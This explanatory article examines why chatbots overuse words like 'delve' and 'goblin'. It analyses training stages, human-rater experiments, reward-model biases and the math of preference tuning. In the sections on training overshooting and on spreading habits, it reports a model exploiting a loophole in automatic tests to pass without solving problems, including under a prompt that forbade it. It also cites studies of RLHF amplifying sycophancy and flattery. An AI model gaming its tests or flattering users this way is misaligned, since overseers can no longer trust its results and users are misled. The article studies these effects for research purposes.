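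A slightly different measure, uses per 10,000 characters of any kind, lets us compare the stages. SFT raised the rate in all five families, by 0.015 to 0.165. Two families also had a copy saved after DPO. In Tülu 3, SFT added 0.019 and DPO added 0.154. In Olmo 2, SFT added 0.077 and DPO added 0.124. In both families, preference tuning (DPO) raised the rate more than SFT did, unlike in Parikh's results.

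Some of these changes are tiny. If the answers averaged 1,000 characters, SFT in Tülu 3 would have added about two uses across more than 1,000 answers, and DPO about 16. The results also depend on whether one counts answers that were cut off at the length limit. When they are excluded, the rate in Olmo 2 falls after SFT instead of rising. In MiMo, another model family, much of the rate comes from repeated text.

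To see whether the DPO data favour the construction, Peng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in the public data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. In the 271,958 pairs for Tülu 3, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 376,910 pairs for Olmo 2, 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones contained it. When the team adjusted for the length of the answers and their share of Chinese characters, neither dataset showed a clear difference. The preferred answers may therefore contain the construction more often only because they are longer or more often in Chinese. DPO on these pairs could still make a model use it more.

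Neither study counted "delve" or "underscore" at each training stage. Together they show that both stages can change how often a model uses an expression, and that the stage responsible may differ between expressions. Running Juzek and Ward's continuation test on each saved copy of Olmo would show more directly at which stage the overuse of style words begins.

### Do these results apply to ChatGPT?

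Even a clear result for Olmo might not hold for ChatGPT, because developers have done very different things in stages with the same name. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the 7B Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers used about 2.3 million examples written by two other tuned models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers of InstructGPT used answers written by people for SFT in 2022.

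Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had learned to overuse "underscore" from preference judgements. Olmo would then learn to overuse it during SFT, by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. The saved copies would correctly show that the overuse entered Olmo during SFT, but it would have started in DeepSeek-R1's preference tuning.

The preference data differ too. Olmo's DPO stage for ordinary chat includes pairs that a GPT model judged, while OpenAI used human judgements for InstructGPT. So if DPO makes a word rarer in Olmo, as it did with "serendipity", this doesn't show how the judgements of OpenAI's raters affected ChatGPT.

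In Mandarin, the open copies showed much less overuse than the commercial models. The largest increase in the open copies at any stage was 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, while the commercial models' rates on the same measure ranged from 1.10 to 3.13, or about 7 to 19 times as much. The open copies had only seven or eight billion parameters and came from older model families, so the difference could be due to size, training text or tuning.

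DeepSeek's models are a closer match for commercial chatbots, because the company publishes the models it offers users. Parikh reports that V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model. When he ran each prompt eight times, V3-0324 repeated a single answer in 35 of the 96 categories, but V3.2 did so in only 7. Since the company didn't train a new base model in between, the difference must come from later training. The test measured one-word answers rather than style words. It also doesn't show whether continued training or a new reinforcement learning method made V3.2's answers more varied, because V3.2 had been through both.

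## Do human raters and reward models prefer these words?

If preference tuning taught chatbots to overuse words like "underscore", raters should choose answers with these words at least slightly more often than answers without them. Juzek and Ward tested this in two experiments. In the first, readers showed no clear preference for the words and tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve". In the second, they chose the version with more overused words 52.4 percent of the time, which could be due to chance. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favour certain styles, but the main studies of them didn't test whether including a word like "delve" raises a text's score.

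### The first experiment

Juzek and Ward took short PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 write two new versions of each. For one version, the prompt asked for words like those on their list of 21, giving four picked at random as examples, and a script made ChatGPT revise the text until it contained at least three words from the list. For the other version, ChatGPT had to avoid all 21 words and 21 similar ones. From 200 pairs they chose 30 for the experiment, including 15 in which the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence. They also made 30 distractor pairs, in which neither version contained the words. These helped hide the study's purpose and showed how people choose without the words' influence.

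Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant was to judge five test pairs, ten distractors and a few items that checked attention and English. After discarding careless and implausibly fast responses, they had 1,822 ratings, including 607 for the test pairs, or about 20 per pair.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference from the distractors wasn't significant (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward then separated the pairs that opened with "delve" from the rest. In the "delve" pairs, participants chose the abstract without the words about 58.2 percent of the time, while in the other pairs they chose the abstract with the words about 51.7 percent of the time. These percentages are based on coefficients from what the paper calls a logistic regression. However,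 the paper treats a coefficient of 0.500 as no preference, which only makes sense if the coefficients are shares.

For the other pairs, the p-value of 0.651 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 44 to 59 percent for how often readers preferred the words, so they may have mildly disliked them or liked them quite a lot. Reliably detecting a true preference of 52.4 percent would take about 3,400 ratings, and these pairs had around 300. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned to split the pairs, and their quality checks removed more ratings than they expected.

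The way Juzek and Ward made the abstracts may also have biased the results against the words. They point out that forcing "surpasses" into an abstract makes it worse if the paper doesn't claim to exceed anything. One of their test abstracts, about blood pressure after spinal injuries, ends with the odd claim that the findings "surpass previous knowledge". A reader who rejected it may have objected to that claim rather than to the word.

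The alternatives also showed signs of chatbot style. The other version of the same abstract mentions the "crucial role" of managing blood pressure, and "crucial" had one of the largest excess gaps in PubMed in 2024. Participants chose between two texts by ChatGPT, so the experiment couldn't detect a general preference for its style.

### Why "delve" may have put readers off

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants recognised "delve" as a chatbot word. Users of Prolific tend to be young and interested in technology, and by 2024 the word was notorious. The author Paul Graham, for example, posted on X about an emailed project proposal that used "delve", and called the word a sign that ChatGPT had written the text, according to the Nigerian news site TheCable. Anyone who had seen such posts might reject an abstract that opened with "This study delves into".

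This would fit the decline of the notorious words in arXiv abstracts starting in April 2024, but Juzek and Ward didn't ask participants whether they associated "delve" with ChatGPT. The openings with "delve" may simply have read worse than the plainer ones.

If the suspicion is right, later experiments of this kind may not show the preferences of the raters whose judgements shaped the first version of ChatGPT. Those raters worked before its release in November 2022, when nobody had reason to be suspicious of "delve", and readers who disliked the word in 2024 could have liked it then.

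### The follow-up

For their August 2025 study, Juzek and Ward stopped telling a model which words to use. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and had the tuned version of Llama 3.2 write 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept only abstracts of 90 to 110 words and, because of the backlash against "delve", removed any that contained one of the original 21 words. These two filters left 8,710 of the 25,000 abstracts.

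They then scored each abstract by how many of the tuned model's favourite words it contained. A word's score was its percentage increase from the base model to the tuned one, divided by 1,000:

score = (f_tuned − f_base) / f_base × 100 / 1,000

Here f is the word's rate per million in the earlier test, in which both models continued the same abstracts. The rate of "revolutionize" increased by 1,160 percent, so each use added 1.16 to an abstract's score. The rate of "of" increased by 2 percent, so each use added 0.002. For each set of keywords, the team paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one. They then used the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps that they could also match for length. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

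The score gives rare words a lot of weight. A single use of "nuanced", which the base model had used only about once, adds 8.3, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract.

This time Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90 percent from Africa and 10 percent from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Their average age was 30. Each participant was asked to judge 20 test pairs, with no distractors. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining 213 supplied 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

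Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference (p < 0.01), based on a test that treats every rating as independent. On that assumption, the 95 percent interval is about 50.9 to 53.9 percent. But the ratings weren't independent, since they all concerned the same 30 pairs and each participant gave about 19 ratings. If two or three of the high-scoring abstracts happened to be better for some other reason, that would skew hundreds of ratings in the same direction.

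The team also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants. It gave the same 52.4 percent, with a z value of 33.2, which Juzek and Ward cite in support of their result. However, this z value tests whether the share differs from zero, not from the 50 percent expected if participants had no preference. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 49.3 to 55.5 percent. This interval includes 50, and the p-value for a difference from 50 percent is about 0.13.

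In the same model, the estimated standard deviation of preferences between pairs is nearly 8 percentage points. With that much variation around an average of 52.4 percent, most readers would prefer the low-scoring abstract in more than a third of such pairs. More ratings of the same 30 pairs would hardly narrow the interval, so the experiment would need more pairs.

When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, as "delve" had. If so, the 54.5 percent is a better estimate of how people respond to words they don't notice. But Juzek and Ward only made this comparison after seeing the data. Readers also seemed to dislike "nuanced" even though it had the largest percentage increase in the tuned model, which fits poorly with the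 explanation that raters' preferences caused the increase.

Other differences between the abstracts may also have affected the choices. For example, an abstract with many of the words the tuned model overuses may contain more of the sentence patterns it overuses. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear differences of this kind, but they don't rule them out.

### Do the participants resemble companies' raters?

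Even a firm preference among these participants wouldn't show what OpenAI's or Meta's raters preferred. Companies publish little about which raters they employ or what instructions they give them. Juzek and Ward also suspect that raters judged academic writing in general rather than scientific English, and that their preferences then carried over to the models' scientific writing.

Working conditions also differ. Juzek and Ward paid about 15 dollars an hour and used quality checks to exclude the fastest and least attentive readers. Those participants were the most likely to judge a text by its impressive words, as Juzek and Ward suspect companies' underpaid, hurried raters do. Hurried raters could therefore prefer these words more strongly than the study found. Comparing the excluded participants' choices with the others' might give a first indication, although many of the excluded participants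 may have clicked at random.

The experiment also can't show that people in Africa or Southeast Asia like these words more than anyone else, because it had no participants from other regions. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words in the first study were becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the preference could be an ordinary generational difference. Showing the same pairs to older readers, and to readers in Britain or the United States, would help separate these explanations.

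Finally, a preference for the tuned model's words doesn't show how the model acquired them. Llama could have learned a word that readers like from example answers during SFT. The preference makes it plausible that DPO increased the word's use, but Meta's own preference pairs would be much better evidence, because one could count how often the preferred answers contained the word.

### Did "delve" come from African English?

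Alex Hern's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, published in the Guardian on 16 April 2024, popularized the hypothesis that "delve" is more common in the English of the people who gave ChatGPT feedback, for example in Nigeria. Those raters would have found the word natural and rewarded answers that used it, and ChatGPT would then have spread their usage to the rest of the world.

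Some of the support came from Nigerians' replies to Paul Graham, who had also claimed that people don't use such words in speech. Pulse Nigeria quotes the Nigerian author Elnathan John, who mocked the idea that "no one used basic words like 'delve' in real life" and invited Graham to Nigeria. These replies are good evidence that the word sounds ordinary to many educated Nigerians and that treating it as proof of chatbot use is unfair to them. The replies don't show how much more often Nigerians use the word than other people.

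The hypothesis also requires that people in these countries did the work of choosing the better of two answers. Juzek and Ward cite a report in Time that OpenAI used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. But identifying toxic text is a different task, and Kenyan English differs from Nigerian English.

Juzek and Ward found no variety of English that favoured their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, but this is only weak evidence against a difference in dialect because most of the corpus's samples are so small. If Nigerians used "delve" three times per million words and people elsewhere used it once, a million-word Nigerian sample would still contain no more uses than a sample of the same size from another country about one time in five. Researchers studying other questions about dialect have since used a collection of about 1.9 billion words of web text from 20 countries.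 It averages 95 million words per country, which would make a threefold difference easy to detect.

Neither experiment tested whether African readers prefer text with "delve". The first included the word, but all its participants were in India. Most participants in the second were in Africa, but Juzek and Ward had removed "delve" from the abstracts.

Dialect also doesn't easily explain the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" far less often than ChatGPT-3.5 but "underscore" 75 times as often. Dialect could explain this only if OpenAI hired raters with a different variety of English for the newer model, or if the raters turned against "delves" but not "underscore". The hypothesis may still be right about "delve" in the early models, but so far the evidence for it is anecdotal.

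### What reward models favour

A reward model "prefers" whichever of two answers it scores higher. Its preferences can differ from those of the people whose judgements it learned from, so a word could be overused even if raters didn't care about it. OpenAI audited its rewards for a single word, "goblin" (see the next section), but most academic studies have looked at broader features.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and then rewrite them again without it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting. They scored the pairs with four reward models and, for each feature, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

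The reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4 percent of the pairs, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from random choices. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15 percent, because people liked lists too.

The team then looked for the source in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. The figure for lists was 65.5 percent. On the rewritten pairs, people tended slightly to reject the exaggerated features, while the reward models tended to favour them. The average correlation between a feature's presence and the choice of answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

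Of the five features, jargon is the most similar to the overuse of "delve". In ordinary training pairs, raters may prefer an answer with jargon because it is also more accurate or more detailed, and the reward model can then learn to reward the jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, people's preference for it was weaker than in the training data, which fits this explanation. Reward models could learn to give high scores to style words like "delve" in the same way.

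To test whether changing the training pairs would help, the team added examples in which the rejected answer contained an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. Changing the training pairs can therefore weaken such a preference, although this doesn't prove that the original imbalance created it.

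But the jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study consists of technical terms. Their example replaces "healthy blood pressure" with a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis", a much bigger change in vocabulary than replacing "explores" with "delves into". The study doesn't show that a reward model would react to the smaller change.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One ranked "freedom" first, while the other gave high scores to "love", "felicity" and "sonder", a word that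 a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

"Sonder" resembles "serendipity", the word chatbots choose most often when they have to pick one. Its high score shows that a reward model can favour a rare word. But in most of the models, common words scored higher than rare ones, and some of this pattern remained after Christian and colleagues allowed for positive words being more common. A bias towards common words can't explain the overuse of "delve", which was rare.

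The study also found that reward models built on the same base model gave more similar rankings, even after accounting for their scores on a standard benchmark. The effect was small, but it suggests that some preferences come from the base model rather than from raters. A reward model starts as a language model and may keep some of that model's associations when developers train it to score answers.

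These one-word scores can't show how the models would score "delve" in an abstract, because "delve" is a bad answer to "what is the greatest thing ever?" whether or not it improves a sentence.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. They used 4,800 answers by 24 models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten language models. For a model m, the measure was

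s_m = log P_m(answer | prompt) / length in bytes

Δs_m = s_m − median of s for the other models

Subtracting the median corrects for text that is easy for every model to predict. If s is −0.50 for one Llama model and the median for the others is −0.55, then Δs is +0.05, so the answer is more typical of that Llama model than of the rest.

Fein and colleagues correlated Δs with the scores from five reward models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative, so a reward model could score one model's style higher and another's lower. They estimate that correlations of this size account for 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the reward models ranked the answers. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since text typical of a better model may deserve a higher score.

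If developers train a chatbot with a reward model that gives higher scores to another model's style, the chatbot could pick up that model's characteristic words. But Δs depends on every token in the answer, including formatting and word order, so the correlation doesn't show whether these words contributed. The team also couldn't calculate Δs for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't release the necessary probabilities.

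A more direct test would use pairs of abstracts that differ in only one expression, such as "explores" and "delves into", and compare their scores in several public reward models. It would need no human raters and could cover all 21 of Juzek and Ward's words.

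## How can a slight preference in training produce heavy overuse?

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference for a word into heavy overuse because its objective multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If raters choose the version with a certain word 56 percent of the time, the model that best meets the objective may use that word about 90 times as often as before tuning. The increase in real training can be much smaller than this, or larger.

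### From choices to scores

Raters only say which of two answers is better, so developers need a rule for turning their choices into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses answer 1 is 50 percent. If answer 1 scores higher by b, the odds of choosing it are exp(b) to 1, so the chance is 52.5 percent when b = 0.1 and 73 percent when b = 1. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

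### How the objective multiplies the odds

The language model then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, which is usually the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this objective as

average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the models are identical. The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β lets the model change a lot to increase reward.

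Each answer therefore contributes r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to the total, weighted by its probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose that answers with "delves" score b higher than answers without it, other things equal. Dividing the total probability of the first group by that of the second cancels Z and leaves

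odds of the word after tuning = odds before · exp(b/β)

Since exp(b) is the raters' preference expressed as odds, the formula raises those odds to the power 1/β, which is the 20th power when β = 0.05.

An overuse factor of 91, the value for "delves" if models processed 30 percent of PubMed abstracts, shows how little preference this takes. The logarithm of 91 is about 4.51, and multiplying by 0.05 gives b ≈ 0.226. The preference odds are then about 1.25 to 1, so raters choose the answer with the word about 56 percent of the time and the other answer 44 percent. The result depends heavily on β:

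| β | b needed for a 91-fold rise | How often raters must choose the answer with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 51.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.090 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.226 | 55.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.451 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.255 | 90.5% |
| 1 | 4.511 | 98.9% |

OpenAI hasn't published the value of β it used for ChatGPT. A value of β also means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

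For a rare word, odds and frequency are almost the same. Multiplying the odds by about 90 would therefore take a word from 1 in every 10,000 answers to about 90 in 10,000. A word that already appears in 20 percent of answers would rise to 96 percent, which is less than five times as often. This is why the same slight preference produces a much larger overuse factor for a rare word like "delves" than for a common one like "potential".

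*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a model at the optimum doesn't simply reproduce the raters' preferences. Suppose the starting model uses "delves into" once for every nine times it uses "explores", and raters prefer "delves into" 56 to 44. At β = 1, the tuned model uses "delves into" about 12 percent of the time, because it stays close to the starting model's ratio. At β = 0.05, it uses "delves into" about 91 percent of the time.

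The 56 percent applies only when the two answers are otherwise equally good, which is rarely true of the pairs that raters see. Vocabulary aside, raters choose an answer that is 2 points better 88 percent of the time. If the word is equally likely to be in the better or the worse answer, b = 0.226 means that raters choose the answer containing it in only 52.4 percent of pairs. That happens to be the share Juzek and Ward measured in their follow-up experiment, so a measured preference that small doesn't rule out a large effect on the model.

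### Why training may stop short

The formula describes the best possible result, which a training run may never reach. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, approximates that result only when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

For a rare word, the incentive to reach the optimum is tiny. Raising a word from 1 to 90 in 10,000 answers at b = 0.226 increases the average reward by about 0.0020 and the penalty by about 0.0016. The net gain is 0.0004, which is easy to miss among the much larger gains from being more accurate or more helpful. Reinforcement learning also uses only the answers that the model writes during training. If it writes 100,000, about ten will contain the word, and other differences between answers will usually affect their scores more than b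 does. The model could get closer to the optimum if it learned to favour a whole formal style that includes the word, because it would see many more examples of the style.

Training can change a model far less than the formula predicts, as an experiment on programming problems shows. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a penalty of β = 0.05 and a reward from automatic tests, which had a loophole that let the model pass without solving the problem. If passing earned one point more than failing, the formula would multiply the odds of passing by exp(20), or about 485 million. The model should have passed nearly every problem it could solve even occasionally. Instead, its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, and it never used the loophole. Part of the shortfall may come from testing it on problems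 it hadn't trained on.

### Why training may overshoot

Without the penalty, the same model used the loophole in 49.8 percent of its answers under the instructions it had trained with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If that answer contains "delves", the model will use the word every time it gets that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a model trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

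Repeated tuning can also compound the effect. If developers start a second round from the tuned model, with the same reward and the same β, the optimum multiplies the odds by 91 again. The odds are then 8,281 times the original odds, even though the penalty was equally strong in both rounds.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF under its assumptions, but it can overshoot when there are few examples. Suppose a word appears in only three pairs, and raters happened to prefer the answer containing it each time. The scores that best fit these choices are infinitely far apart. DPO's training loss keeps falling as the preferred answers become more probable relative to the rejected ones, so β no longer limits the gap for those pairs. In practice, the gap is limited by the model's flexibility and by when training ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions a variant with a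 different penalty that, unlike standard DPO, is provably robust to such over-optimisation.

The assumption that other things are equal can also fail. Shapira and colleagues derived a more general condition for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the condition also applies to whether an answer contains "delves". Training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have the trait than among those that don't.

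When β is small, this average gives far more weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that all answers without the word score 0. Of the answers with it, 90 percent score −0.1 and 10 percent score 0.4, so answers with the word score slightly lower on average. At β = 1, the word becomes a little rarer. At β = 0.05, its odds rise almost 300-fold, because the few answers that score 0.4 dominate the average. A word can therefore become more common even if most answers that contain it score below average.

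An overuse factor measured on a finished model doesn't show how closely training approached the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the variety of a model's answers can differ from that of human text partly because of the objective itself and partly because of imperfect estimates and training. More data may remove the second part of the difference but not the first.

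### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had started to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and traces the overuse to a particular reward.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

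The creatures appeared even more often with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, which called for a playful mentor who makes fun of pretension. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

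The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this by itself. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

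### Spreading beyond the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that use of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without that prompt.

A model uses the same internal numbers for all prompts, so a change that makes goblins more probable in one context can make them more probable in another. The formula for the optimum wouldn't predict this because it treats every prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy answers would leave all the others unchanged.

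How far such a habit spreads beyond the prompt used in training varies a great deal. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach small open models to mention goblins, with a different system prompt in each run. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and in 39.4 percent under other prompts. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

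That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, since Nerdy was also a playful mentor. But OpenAI's models acquired the habit through reinforcement learning, and in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, use of the test loophole did spread. Without the penalty, a model that learned to use it under one system prompt also used it in 41.8 to 54.7 percent of its answers under three others, including one that forbade it. Earlier training also affects how much a habit varies between prompts. When a model first learned to mention goblins without any system prompt and was then trained on the same habit under another prompt, the average gap between prompts was 4.8 points instead of 63.5.

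OpenAI describes a second route, through text that the model writes itself. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain "goblin", so the model writes the word more often during training. When OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for SFT, they teach the word directly to the same model or a new one. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar habits.

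Imitation alone would only preserve the habit. If 1 percent of the example answers mention a goblin, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention goblins in 1 percent of its answers. The word becomes more common if later preference tuning rewards it again, since the formula then multiplies a higher starting probability. It can also become more common if developers keep only the highest-scoring answers as examples. Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the best of several answers favours the same kinds of traits as preference tuning, although choosing one answer out of ten can make a word at most ten times as common.

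Because of this loop, a habit that began with a reward in one model may first appear in a later model after SFT, as with Olmo imitating DeepSeek-R1.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creatures appeared less often in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The creatures appeared even more often in its responses than in GPT-5.4's, although OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5. The company doesn't say how much of this came from the example answers and how much from the reward.

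OpenAI couldn't quickly undo that training, so it added an instruction to Codex. The model was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo reported that Google employee Barron Roth had posted chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins several times in one day.

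### How strong is the evidence?

People outside OpenAI have confirmed the rise but not its cause. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, posted a chart from its own traffic showing how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll". *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as saying that the rise was real and that Arena itself had no instruction against mentioning creatures.

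The post also describes a short test in which five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Goblins appeared in 2 of the 50 answers, and in none of GPT-5.5's. Ten answers per model are too few to detect an occasional habit, though the post took the result as evidence against RLHF as the cause. A model that mentions goblins in 1 percent of answers will produce none in ten attempts about 90 percent of the time. Most of the other prompts asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor.

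OpenAI had access to the training records, so its explanation is much stronger than an outsider's guess. But it hasn't published the underlying data, so nobody else can repeat the audit. Creature words went with higher scores in 76.2 percent of the datasets, but OpenAI doesn't say how much higher. Without that difference and the value of β, one can't calculate how large a rise the reward should have caused. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either. A share of 76.2 percent requires at least 21, and if there were exactly 21, chance alone would produce a share at least that high a little over 1 percent of the time.

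The audit also compared different answers to the same task. Answers with "goblin" may have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word itself. Either preference would make the word more common. To separate the two, researchers could replace "goblin" with a plainer word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score both versions.

The habit may also have started before the rise that OpenAI measured. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, reports that goblins and gremlins began to appear regularly in its author's own chats in late March 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1. It also notes that users of the blogging site Tumblr often call themselves goblins, and that Tumblr's parent company reportedly made a deal in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its data. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also says the habit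 may have begun before November. An earlier origin would fit OpenAI's explanation, because the formula multiplies a probability that the model already has. The model could have learned goblin metaphors from its training text, and the reward could then have made them common.

### From "goblin" to "delve"

The goblin case makes it more plausible that a reward caused the overuse of "delve". It shows that a reward can favour a word its designers never meant to encourage, and that the word can spread to responses the reward didn't cover.

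But the two rewards were probably very different. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to encourage one playful style, and creature metaphors are an obvious way to be playful. ChatGPT's general training was meant to produce helpful answers of every kind, and nobody has shown that its rewards favoured "delve". A general reward applies to every response, so it could affect ChatGPT's output more than the Nerdy reward did, but any accidental preference for one word might also be much weaker.

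The loop through reused answers is also less likely to explain the overuse in the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used human-written answers for the SFT of InstructGPT, ChatGPT's close predecessor, and there were few chatbot answers to reuse then. The loop is more likely to explain words that became common in later models, such as "underscore" in GPT-4o-mini.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. They call preference training a plausible contributor to the overuse of words like "delve", but consider the mechanism unsettled. If OpenAI still has the reward model from ChatGPT's original training, it could measure b by swapping "delves into" for "explores" and comparing the scores. The value of β used in that training would then show whether the reward was strong enough to explain the overuse.
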